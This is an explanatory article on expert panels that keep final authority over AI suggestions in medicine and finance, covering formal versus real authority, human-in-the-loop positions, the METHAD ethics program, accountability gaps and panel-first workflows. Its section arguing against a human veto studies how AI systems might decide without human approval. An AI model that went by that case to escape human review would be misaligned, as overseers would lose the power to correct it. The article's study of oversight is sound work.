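# Expert panels with the final say over AI suggestions: the medical and financial record

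## What it means for an expert panel to keep the final say

Some expert panels now receive proposals from artificial intelligence (AI) systems but keep the power to decide. Hospitals, pension funds, company boards and health insurers have all tried versions of this arrangement. The software ranges from older programs that match a patient's record against treatment guidelines to large language models, which write a recommendation with reasons. Here, an *AI suggestion* is an output that proposes a course of action and has no effect until a person adopts it.

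Expert panels existed before AI software. An *advisory body* is a standing group of qualified people that gives recommendations or decisions on cases others bring to it. A clinical ethics committee, for example, helps staff, patients and families who disagree about what they ought to do. A *tumour board* is a meeting of specialists that recommends treatment for individual cancer patients. An *investment committee* decides how to invest money, or advises trustees or a board on how to invest it. *Proxy advisers* are firms that recommend how investors should vote their shares.

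*Final authority* means the recognised power to accept, change or reject a suggestion, together with responsibility for the result. A person can have one without the other. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields, found that clinicians in health care kept both the decision and the accountability for it. Elsewhere in the study, the system's output was final, and workers had to explain to customers a decision they had not made. An *override* is a decision by the person in charge that departs from the AI suggestion. Liu and Xu (2025) add in *Human-controllable AI* that the changed result has to take effect, so a doctor's correction that the software ignores is not an override.

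### Two chains of advice

Many panels only advise, so they have the final say over the AI suggestion but little else. Two invented cases show how the steps fit together.

A 71-year-old woman has dialysis three times a week and tells her kidney specialist that she wants to stop, knowing that she will die without it. She has a history of depression, and the staff disagree about whether to accept her refusal. The specialist refers the case to the hospital's ethics committee. An AI system reads the referral and suggests that the staff continue dialysis for four more weeks while a psychiatrist treats her depression, then ask her again whether she wants to stop.

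The committee may reject this, and in part it does. It wants someone to assess the patient's capacity (her ability to understand and weigh the choice) this week. This is only a recommendation, because under the professional rule ethics committees advise and do not decide, so the specialist may decline to follow it. If the patient has capacity, she may refuse dialysis whatever the system, the committee and the specialist have proposed, though she could not in general oblige the specialist to give a treatment that he thought useless. Nobody can sue the software or strike it off a professional register. The committee answers for the quality of its advice, the specialist for the patient's care, and the hospital for having installed the system.

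At a pension fund, an AI system suggests moving 5 per cent of the assets out of government bonds and into private loans to companies, which pay more but are hard to sell quickly. The investment committee thinks 5 per cent is too much and recommends 2. The trustees, who hold the money for the fund's members, can refuse even that, and they answer to the members for how carefully they decided. In some funds, the trustees have delegated these decisions to the committee, and a manager makes the trade after the committee votes. The trustees then answer for whom they appointed and how closely they supervised them.

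A careless committee does more damage when nobody after it can refuse its decision. The dialysis patient can stop the process, but the pension fund's members have no vote on the trade, though they too bear the result.

### Three powers in one phrase

"Final say" can conflate three powers: setting the question, choosing the answer, and putting the answer into effect. In economics, *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) makes a similar division, splitting decisions in organisations into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation, and monitoring of the people who carry them out. The same people usually initiate and implement, while others ratify and monitor. An AI system that serves a panel breaks this pattern because it initiates without implementing. Limiting the system to initiation still leaves it with a good deal of influence,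 since it generates the proposals the panel chooses among.

In the dialysis case, the system could not choose the answer or carry it out, but it wrote the summary the committee used. The summary described a depressed patient refusing treatment, so the committee talked about depression. Suppose the patient had also told a nurse that the journeys to the hospital exhausted her. If the summary had included that remark, the committee might have asked whether she could have dialysis at home, and the four-week plan might never have come up. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the same effect at the scale of institutions, where AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone decides, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the point that whoever controls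 which evidence and alternatives people see can shape their decision without having any right to approve it.

A panel that can reject any proposal may still let most through. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why with a model that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. With probability E, the superior learns what every project is worth; otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. If the superior learns the projects' values, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome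 with probability (1 − E) × e, despite having no right to decide.

In a made-up example, a committee is the superior and an AI system is the subordinate. If the members understand four cases in ten well enough to decide for themselves, and the system has a well-founded proposal in nine cases in ten, the proposal settles 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, of cases. If the caseload grows until the members understand only one case in ten that well, the share rises to 81 per cent, even though the committee's formal powers have not changed.

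How much a superior loses by deferring to a subordinate depends on how closely their aims agree. Let B be the value to the superior of her favourite project, and α the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. Her expected payoff is then E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B, minus the disutility of her own effort. When α is close to 1, she loses almost nothing by deferring and saves time, but when α is low, she approves many projects that she would have turned down had she known more.

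In this model, *rubber-stamping*, or formally approving a case without examining it, is a sensible response to ignorance. In that respect it differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, which researchers have measured in experiments. The model is highly simplified, since each party knows either everything or nothing. Its subordinate is also a person, with a career and private benefits to protect. Software has neither, so any gap between its suggestions and the panel's aims must have another cause.

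*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) identifies the vendor as one such origin. Companies that sell language models first put them through alignment training, which adjusts a model towards goals such as safety and honesty. A hospital or a fund can then write its own instructions, but it cannot undo that training. Park represents the limit as a budget. If a model given a neutral wording recommends option B in a share p of repeated runs, the customer needs a budget of at least ½ ln(½ ÷ p) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − p)) to tip it towards option A. This formula measures the distance between the model's tendency and an even split. The minimum budget is 0.51 at p = 0.90, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999, so almost nothing the customer writes will overcome a strong enough tendency.

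Park also tested models on 20 two-option business scenarios and a set of ranking tasks. After alignment training, Meta's Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The training also changed which stakeholders the model put first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are closed, so Park could only infer the limits their vendors had set from the models' rigid behaviour. No committee took part in the tests, so they show what advice a panel might receive but not how far it would follow that advice.

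An organisation can add to a system's influence through its own rules. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that machine outputs can gain authority in this way without the system holding authority as a person in a post does. A hospital might, for instance, require written reasons from a committee that departs from the system's suggestion but not from one that follows it. Such a rule doesn't give the software a vote, but it makes following the suggestion easier than departing from it.

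*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* holds that approval has substance only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it upwards. When these conditions are not met, that person may still take the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, relay a warning about a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients become scapegoats for failures that began in an opaque system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says that adding a human to a decision does not by itself improve the outcome and should not serve to deflect accountability.

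### In the loop, on the loop and over it

Writers on AI describe degrees of human involvement by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces a result, but they use the terms inconsistently. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, written by an expert group and reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, describe a human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) uses the same phrase for a system that does the work itself and calls on a person for the exceptions. Malmqvist and Barber call their own software "AI-in-the-loop". It suggests redactions to British planning officers and removes nothing until an officer confirms each item. Most other writers would say the officer is in the loop.

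*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate". If the system's choice goes ahead, the person is a "switch". The difference can look small. A system that acts once a manager approves has a gate, while one that gives the manager an hour to veto has a switch. If the manager is away for that hour, only the second system acts. *Human in the loop* here means the gate, so a person must act before each decision takes effect.

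A person can also be less directly involved and set only goals and limits. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it being over the loop. The EU group's "human in command" is a related but broader idea. It includes the power to decide when and how to use a system, or not to use it at all, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The pension fund could have people in all three positions at once.

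| Position | If the person does nothing | At the pension fund | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Nothing takes effect | The committee votes on each proposed trade | Approval becomes rubber-stamping when cases pile up |
| On the loop | The system's choice goes ahead | Software rebalances the portfolio daily while a manager watches and can halt it | Attention fades |
| Over the loop | The system carries on within its limits | Trustees cap private loans at 5 per cent and review the totals each quarter | Harm to an individual comes to light late |

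An expert panel that must vote before anything happens is in the loop, but Baum and Laux point out that this does not amount to oversight, since a person whose approval is required can click "approve" on every case without judging any of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the EU's AI Act requires beyond presence, including the ability to interpret a system's outputs, to stay alert to automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system produces.

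Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file can still reason independently of the score, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through a computer-generated overlay cannot, because the overlay is part of what she sees. A committee that reads the AI system's summary before it opens the patient's file is somewhat closer to the surgeon's position than the judge is. The procedural answer is *panel-first order*, in which the panel records its own decision before it sees the AI suggestion. Long before such systems existed, Aghion and Tirole noticed the value of starting early, remarking that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to approve it.

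### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about these arrangements are useful for different questions. Argument can establish what follows from a premise, such as that only a person can bear responsibility, and where two sides really disagree, but not how often committees rubber-stamp suggestions. A formal model makes its assumptions explicit and can reveal a mechanism, as Aghion and Tirole's does for overload, but someone still has to find out how many cases a real committee understands well.

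Institutional records, such as statutes, charters, guidelines and minutes, show who held which power on paper and sometimes how often they used it. These counts need careful interpretation. For example, Malmqvist and Barber recorded that users accepted 92 per cent of the planning software's suggestions in a controlled trial before its pilot in four local authorities. Users could have accepted that many because the suggestions were good or because they checked them carelessly.

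Experiments can separate the two explanations. Researchers plant errors among the suggestions, or show the suggestions to only some experts, chosen at random, so they can tell what caused any difference in the decisions. These experiments are less realistic than actual practice because the participants often work alone on written cases, with no patient or client waiting.

A panel study compares AI suggestions with a real panel's decisions and usually reports *concordance*, the share of cases in which the two match. High concordance does not show that either was right. If the members saw the suggestion before deciding, it may have caused some of the agreement. Case reports describe a single case or institution. They can prove that something is possible and suggest how it happened, but they can't show how common it is.

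## The arguments over letting an AI system decide

An AI system has independent power when its output takes effect without anyone adopting it. Some writers would refuse AI systems this power no matter how accurate they become, while others think a human veto can do more harm than good. Much of the dispute concerns clinical ethics, where a team in Munich has built a program that gives advice on individual patients.

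### How METHAD advises on a patient

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor. The user enters 20 details about a patient and a proposed treatment, such as how much the treatment might lengthen her life, how likely that is, what risks she would accept and whether she has the capacity to decide. The program returns a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). A score of 0.5 or above counts as approval.

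METHAD calculates this number with a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a small network in which people have given every node a meaning. It has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes hold the user's entries, and others stand for three principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook on medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each node multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 and passes it on. The calculation repeats until the values settle. The team set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random guesses, keeps those whose outputs come closest to a set of model answers, and combines and mutates them over many generations.

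The reference answers came from 69 cases, mostly in published casebooks. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the team's own ethicists wrote down what an ethics committee would most likely have decided. METHAD matched the answers in 92 per cent of the cases it had trained on and 75 per cent of those it had not, compared with about half for a coin toss. On unfamiliar cases, it did best with patients who refused treatment (92 per cent) and much worse with requests for futile treatment (60 per cent).

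Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, oppose using AI in place of clinical ethicists, the specialists who advise staff, patients and families in many large hospitals. They expect the idea to attract administrators, especially at rural or poorly funded hospitals, because a software licence costs less than a trained expert.

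### Byrnes and Robinson's dilemma

Their main objection is about how much authority the program's advice should have. They illustrate it with a case adapted from one author's work as an ethicist. A 17-year-old who has had HIV since birth, and has taken antiretroviral drugs all his life, starts refusing them during a hospital stay for something minor. The nurses know how dangerous this is, but he understands his situation well, and they are also troubled by the thought of forcing the drugs on him. They consult the program.

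Suppose the hospital has told its staff that the advice is optional, and the program recommends respecting the boy's refusal. The nurses understand the ethics of the case no better than before. Those who already leaned towards respecting his refusal will follow the advice, and the others will probably ignore it. To decide whether to follow it, they still have to answer their original question, so entering the data was a wasted step.

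The hospital might instead make the advice binding, on the ground that the program has more ethical expertise than the staff. Suppose this time it recommends forcing the drugs on the patient twice a day. Perhaps the training cases included nobody like him, the software has a bug, or a nurse mistyped an entry. The nurses may suspect a mistake, but they have no power to act on it. Once following the advice is standard practice, people are unlikely to recognise bad advice, and the fault may stay in the program. The program can therefore do an ethicist's work only if staff can't ignore its guidance, which leaves them unable to guard against its mistakes.

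A hospital could employ ethicists to check the program's advice. Byrnes and Robinson object that an ethicist can check the advice only by reviewing the case herself, which removes the saving that made the program attractive. But she may not need to review every case. If staff disputed the advice in 20 cases out of 100, she could review only those 20, and several small hospitals could share one ethicist. She would, however, miss cases in which the staff agreed with wrong advice.

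Supporters of METHAD can reply that its makers never proposed a binding program. Meier and colleagues did not intend it to be used unsupervised "in the foreseeable future" and thought it essential that people could override or appeal its decisions. This addresses the worry about binding advice but not the worry that optional advice is useless. They also suggested that patients and relatives might use METHAD for informal guidance in cases too minor for an ethics committee, where no committee would catch a mistake. They thought machines might one day replace human ethical judgement in some settings, such as emergencies that require more decisions than people can make.

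Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, offer a better defence of optional advice. They too want AI to assist people, not replace them, and they explain how a committee can gain even from advice it rejects. METHAD shows how much weight it gives to autonomy and to the patient's welfare. A committee that thinks welfare should count for more can then say why, stating a reason that might otherwise have remained an intuition.

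Optional advice can also change how confident people are without changing what they decide. If a program is right in three out of four cases like the boy's, a nurse who has no view either way should become 75 per cent confident in its answer. A colleague who was 90 per cent sure of the opposite should drop to 75 per cent, which may be enough for her to keep her view but ask for a second opinion. In *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) similarly calls AI advice an "epistemic nudge" and not the clinician's superior or equal.

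But the calculation assumes that the program has a track record on similar cases and that its mistakes are independent of the nurse's. Byrnes and Robinson point out that its output depends on how staff describe the case. If they misjudge how well the boy understands his illness, the program's answer will contain the same mistake.

Byrnes and Robinson argue that the dilemma doesn't rule out human ethicists, even though staff can ignore them too. An ethicist gives reasons, which puts pressure on anyone who disagrees to answer them, and she can respond in turn. She can also learn details that don't fit on a form, and she and the staff may end up reaching a decision together. METHAD can't do any of this. A current language model can at least hold the conversation, so this part of the argument is weaker against newer systems.

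### Who answers for the decision

The accountability argument applies to any field in which one party decides for another:

1. Whoever has the power to decide about another person's treatment or money should answer for the decision to the people it affects, and face a sanction for deciding badly.
2. An AI system cannot answer to anyone in this sense, and no one can sanction it.
3. An AI system should therefore not have the power to decide.

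Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, apply similar reasoning to company directors. They argue that an algorithm cannot bear civil or criminal liability or carry a director's duties. They repeat the complaint of Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century English judge, about having no "soul to damn" and no "body to kick". But Thurlow was talking about corporations, and the law has since held them to account by making them pay for harm and placing duties on the people who run them. Perhaps it could similarly make the vendor or the hospital answer for what an AI system does.

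This may still leave a *responsibility gap*, which Hirmiz describes as a harm with no appropriate agent to hold responsible. Suppose a program whose decisions are binding harms a patient. The nurse followed an instruction, the programmers did not foresee the case, and the administrators bought a product that had passed its tests. Each contributed, but none had the kind of control that normally justifies blame. Insurance could compensate the patient, but Mozzarelli and Schneider endorse the objection that it only repairs damage afterwards. Company law also tries to prevent bad decisions, through incentives and duties that assume a human makes them.

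Byrnes and Robinson think authority comes before responsibility, because blame for an outcome depends largely on who could have prevented it. A hospital that forbids its nurses to depart from the program's advice can't fairly blame them for following it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* adds that most writing on oversight concerns the professional who uses the system, but the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand and question it.

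The accountability argument shows that an identifiable person with real control must answer for what a system does, but it doesn't support its conclusion that a person must approve each decision. A pension fund's trustees could let software rebalance the portfolio within set limits and answer for those limits, much as they already answer for the managers they appoint. Such an arrangement is harder to accept in the boy's case, where one decision could do serious harm before anyone reviewed the system.

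### Reasons for the patient

According to the argument from justification, staff owe patients and clients both decisions and the reasons for them. If a system gives no reasons that staff can understand and pass on, they cannot meet this duty by relying on its output, so the system should not make the final decision.

In the 17-year-old's case, the human ethicist supplied such reasons, which the team could explain to his family. It can be right to force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially if a single dose is enough. But this boy would have needed force twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could help him in the long term only if he cooperated.

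If a program had given the same advice, the team would have known only that it had ranked the boy's autonomy above his health. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more points. METHAD's weights are visible, but they don't explain why autonomy should prevail here and not in a case where one dose would be enough.

Human judgement can be opaque too. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues note that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing the source of those intuitions. Still, a family can ask a committee for its reasons, and the committee may change its mind if it finds it has none.

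Language models don't necessarily solve the problem. They can write good reasons for another program's recommendation, but those may not be why the program made it. Byrnes and Robinson consider having ChatGPT explain an ethics program's recommendations. They compare the result to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches Google for respectable reasons to give the patient.

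This example confuses two things that people may want from an explanation. The boy's family may want to know whether stopping the drugs is right, and a good reason will do for that wherever it came from, provided the staff have examined it and agree with it. The hospital may want to know whether the program works properly, which depends on what actually produced the output. A list of plausible reasons can hide a fault in the program, just as the obstetrician's list hides the golf. Language models now give reasons along with the recommendation, but users still can't assume that those reasons produced it. Written reasons are therefore useful to someone who will judge the case herself, but they are much weaker grounds for letting the system decide without her.

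### Advice with no agreed right answer

Before a hospital gives an AI system power over patients, it should have evidence that the system decides well. To collect that evidence, the hospital needs a standard for correct decisions. Ethics has no agreed standard, at least for the cases people find hard, so the hospital cannot get the evidence and should not give the system that power.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe software that learned to find lung cancer partly from early scans in which radiologists had seen nothing but later information confirmed the disease. It could therefore outperform the radiologists. The ethics program METHAD had no such confirmation to learn from, only verdicts that ethicists had reached or would probably have reached, so at best it could learn to copy them. Its training cases were also fairly easy, and it is unclear whether their patterns extend to a case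 like that of Charlie Gard, a British baby, where the question was whether a tiny chance of an acceptable life justified months of painful intensive care.

Meier and colleagues accept that ethical questions in medicine rarely have objectively correct answers. They left Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, justice, out of METHAD because countries and theorists disagree about what makes a distribution of health care fair. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call including it an ethical responsibility of the field. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compare METHAD with a rival model of moral judgement based on the agent, the deed and the consequences. METHAD's 75 per cent measures agreement with answers chosen for one approach to ethics, and another approach might have produced different answers.

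Most ethicists agree that doctors must not treat a competent adult against her will, even to save her life. METHAD at first did badly on such cases. When a Jehovah's Witness refused a blood transfusion, for example, its score for treating the patient anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the model answer. The team recognised this as a mistake and reduced the error by adding cases in which autonomy was decisive. On a more contested question, the team could have mistaken the same error for a reasonable opinion.

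Ethics committees haven't passed an accuracy test either, so if the lack of a standard rules out the program, it seems to rule out the committee as well. The case for the committee has to rest on something else, such as its members' ability to explain themselves or the fairness of its procedure. According to research that Meier and colleagues cite, people care about a fair procedure as much as the result. The lack of a standard doesn't show that committees decide better than programs, but it does stop anyone from arguing that a program should take over because it is more accurate.

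Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest a more modest use for AI in hard cases. A program could show which priorities support ending treatment and which support continuing it, and people would then choose between those priorities. The same division of work would suit an investment committee. A fund can eventually compare a system's forecasts with actual returns, but returns can't show how much risk its members ought to bear.

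### One mistake in many places

Panels that decide separately tend to make different mistakes, so most of the damage stays local and one panel can learn from another. If a single system decides for all of them, any systematic mistake it makes affects every panel at once. On this argument, panels should not all hand their decisions to one system, even if it is somewhat better than the average panel.

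Suppose 100 hospitals each face the same kind of case, and each committee independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average, ten will get it wrong, and the chance that 30 or more will is below one in a million. Now suppose they all rely on a program with a 5 per cent chance of mishandling that kind of case. The average falls to five mistakes, but there is a 95 per cent chance of none and a 5 per cent chance of 100. Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is for all the mistakes to happen together.

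Byrnes and Robinson warn that bugs and gaps in the training data can become entrenched once staff treat a program as authoritative. They have a single hospital in mind, but a vendor could sell a program with the same bug to many hospitals.

However, human panels are less independent than the example assumes, because their members read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A vendor can also correct a program everywhere with one update, whereas a bad habit shared by 100 committees may last for years. But someone must first notice the mistake, usually by comparing the program's answer with a different one. Those comparisons continue if a panel goes first but stop if the system decides alone. Hospitals could instead buy different systems, since language models can disagree about the same ethical case, but a patient's treatment might then depend on the hospital's choice of vendor.

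Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose training one system on verdicts from many committees. This should dilute the faults of any single committee but would preserve those that most committees share.

### The case against a human veto

The strongest reason to let an AI system decide is that people may make its decisions worse. Suppose a system answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a panel overrides ten of its answers. If four of those ten were wrong, the panel corrects four answers and makes six right ones wrong, so the total falls from 95 to 93. If all mistakes are equally serious, overrides help only when the system is wrong in more than half of the cases the panel picks. Meeting that threshold gets harder as the system improves. If the system answers 99 correctly, the panel can raise the total only by overriding the one wrong answer and nothing else. The errors a panel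 introduces can kill patients in medicine and lose money in finance. Experiments have measured how often experts' overrides make decisions worse.

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so a panel might reasonably spoil six routine decisions to prevent one death. But that defence requires people to catch the serious mistakes, and Mozzarelli and Schneider cite research suggesting that human monitors are better at detecting a machine's small mistakes than at fixing its large ones.

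Human panels are also inconsistent and slow. Two committees may treat similar patients differently, or one committee may change its answer depending on which fact it discusses first. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues attribute some of this to limited attention and working memory, which make it hard to weigh every relevant factor in a long case. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, note complaints about delays at the boards that approve medical research. In their study, language models found errors in some key parts of research protocols. They recommend using the models to screen proposals before the board meets, which would save time and leave the decision with the board. Greater consistency is a weaker reason to let a system decide, because it can make the same mistake in every similar case.

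A third objection is that a human decider may exist mainly to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced this idea, based on a study of well-known accidents involving automated systems and their news coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone, in the summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. A doctor who must approve 200 recommendations in a morning could be in this position. Her signature makes it look as though someone is accountable, but she doesn't have time to find the mistakes she will be blamed for.

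Adding a person can make it harder to see who was in control, so accountability can be a reason against giving a person the final say. This does not mean the system should decide alone. The hospital could instead give the doctor fewer cases and more time, or hold the managers who set her workload responsible.

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, makes a related case about government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He concluded from the available evidence that people are unable to provide the oversight required. In a newspaper interview that the Ford School summarised in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he explained that overseers have many cases to review and little time. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse,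 because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable without fixing it. He warns that vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability for the harm the tool does.

Green's alternative has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Then the public must have a chance to review and approve the plan democratically before the agency adopts it. Green's argument does not support letting the algorithm decide alone. If an agency cannot show that its overseers can catch the tool's mistakes, his rule would bar the tool, whereas an oversight requirement might have allowed it. Hospitals and pension funds differ from government agencies, but they could apply the same test before buying a system. Some laws now reserve particular decisions for people, and his criticism applies to any that do so without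 requiring a check that the person can make those decisions.

### Approving a merger

Mozzarelli and Schneider believe that a human in the loop can work for a company's routine decisions but is inadequate for strategic ones. In high-frequency trading or checks for money laundering, people have already written the rules, so a supervisor can test whether the machine applied them correctly. A merger has no such rules, and directors can frame the decision in many ways that lead to different answers. Important factors may also be missing from the data. For example, an algorithm choosing a director might fail to account for whether two people can work together.

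EU law mainly requires human overseers to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A merger can be a bad business decision without harming any of these. To catch that kind of mistake, the overseer would have to judge the entire decision again, including factors the system left out. Mozzarelli and Schneider argue that this would overload her, leaving her with broad formal powers and duties she couldn't fulfil. They compare her to the driver of a self-driving car whose software hands back control just before a crash, too late for even the best driver to avoid it.

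They nevertheless reject a ban on AI in strategic decisions, partly because directors might use it secretly. They cite a 2023 Salesforce survey of 14,000 workers in which more than a quarter used AI at work, over half of them without formal approval. They want the law to regulate how directors and AI systems work together, so that decisions made with AI meet standards equivalent to those for decisions made without it. They would exclude an algorithm where a legal safeguard depends on debate among directors with different views and nobody can show that the safeguard still works with the algorithm involved. They leave the detailed criteria to future work. Their legal analysis identifies a weakness in the rules, but it doesn't study how boards behave or show how often companies suffer from that weakness.

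### If the system were always right

If an AI system never made a mistake, Byrnes and Robinson's worry about binding advice would disappear, since staff would have nothing to guard against. So would the risk of repeating one error across many panels, and every override would do harm. These arguments for a veto depend on the system making mistakes, so they weaken as it becomes more accurate.

Even if an AI system were always right, a patient would still be entitled to reasons, which better explanations could provide but greater accuracy alone could not. She would also keep the right to refuse treatment, which has never depended on her doctors being wrong, and someone would still have to answer to her if the hospital ignored that right. In ethics, nobody could establish that the system was always right without first settling the disagreements about values that make some cases difficult.

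The moral crumple zone may get worse as systems become very good but not perfect. An approver who has seen 1,000 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely, but people will still blame her if it is wrong.

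## How a panel's workflow can be arranged

A hospital or fund can control when an approver sees the AI suggestion, what she writes down beforehand and which cases reach her. Just telling her to concentrate is unlikely to help much. The workflow can be arranged in at least five ways, which differ mainly in whether anyone judges the case without the system's help.

### Showing the AI suggestion first

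In the simplest arrangement, the system reads the case file and writes a suggestion, and the panel members receive both before they meet. They discuss the case and accept, change or reject the suggestion. The minutes record the suggestion and the decision, but not what the panel would have decided alone. If a pension fund's committee receives a suggestion to put 5 per cent into private loans and settles on 4, nobody can tell whether its members would otherwise have chosen 4 or nothing.

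Advice has more influence when it comes early. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, participants watched videos of television game show contestants talking to each other and predicted who would cooperate. An algorithm that was significantly better at this than the participants flagged some of the videos. Participants relied significantly more on flags they saw before a video than on flags they saw after it.

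*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments with teams, which resemble panels more than individuals working alone do. Teams that received advice earlier adopted it more readily and made better predictions, but they put less effort into working out together how the problem worked. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their predictions worse. Showing the suggestion first therefore suits a panel that already has good evidence that the system performs well on the kind of case the panel reviews.

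### Panel-first order

In panel-first order, the members get the file without the AI suggestion. Each privately writes down an answer, a confidence level and a main reason. They discuss the case and record a provisional decision before the secretary releases the suggestion. The panel then keeps or revises its decision, and the record shows the provisional and final decisions with the time of each. At least one tumour board has decided its cases before seeing the AI's answers.

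Researchers use a similar procedure, the judge-advisor system, to measure how far people rely on advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features highlighted in the explanation to show that they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. A panel that copies these steps can see how often advice changes its decisions, but only in cases where its first decision differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the advice.

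Experiments have given conflicting results on how much it matters when people see the AI advice. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who saw AI advice after making a diagnosis, physicians who saw it along with the clinical information, and physicians who received none. Those who diagnosed first did best. They studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

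Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no advantage in having doctors form their own view first. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after assessing written cases themselves. Doctors who saw it before scored 85 per cent and those who saw it after scored 82 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, seeing the AI's opinion first was better by a statistically significant 8.9 per cent.

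In the trial, doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis. A panel that wants an independent suggestion should therefore have the system produce it before anyone enters the panel's view, then keep it sealed until the panel has made its provisional decision.

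Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people defensive. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation medicine) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Committing to an answer first helped them reflect on cases of medium difficulty, but could make them worse at hard ones, where being contradicted by the AI seemed to threaten their standing as experts. When they saw the AI's answer alongside the video, they resisted it less but risked automation bias in simpler cases.

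Confidence also affects whether people accept an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers on which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI. Those with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those with the highest. Confidence still predicted switching after the researchers allowed for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but the result is a reason for a panel to record its members' confidence and to review cases where a very confident majority rejected the suggestion.

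Panel-first order also takes time, which is a problem for a doctor in a resuscitation room but not for an ethics committee that meets in a few days. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested displays for medical emergencies. In 103 of the 306 instances where a correct recommendation was due to appear, participants answered and moved on before it did.

### Independent judgements and a second person

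After deciding first, the members still have to judge whether the AI's disagreement is a good reason to change their minds. The *hybrid confirmation tree* gives this job to someone who has not yet taken a side. *Confirmation trees* (2023) proposed the procedure, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out when it helps:

1. One person and the AI system each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer.
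2. If the two answers match, that answer stands.
3. If they differ, a second person answers, and her answer stands.

The second person should judge the case without knowing what the first person or the system said. The record then holds two or three independent answers. A panel could take the first person's place, and a senior colleague or another panel could settle disagreements. However, the researchers studied only individuals.

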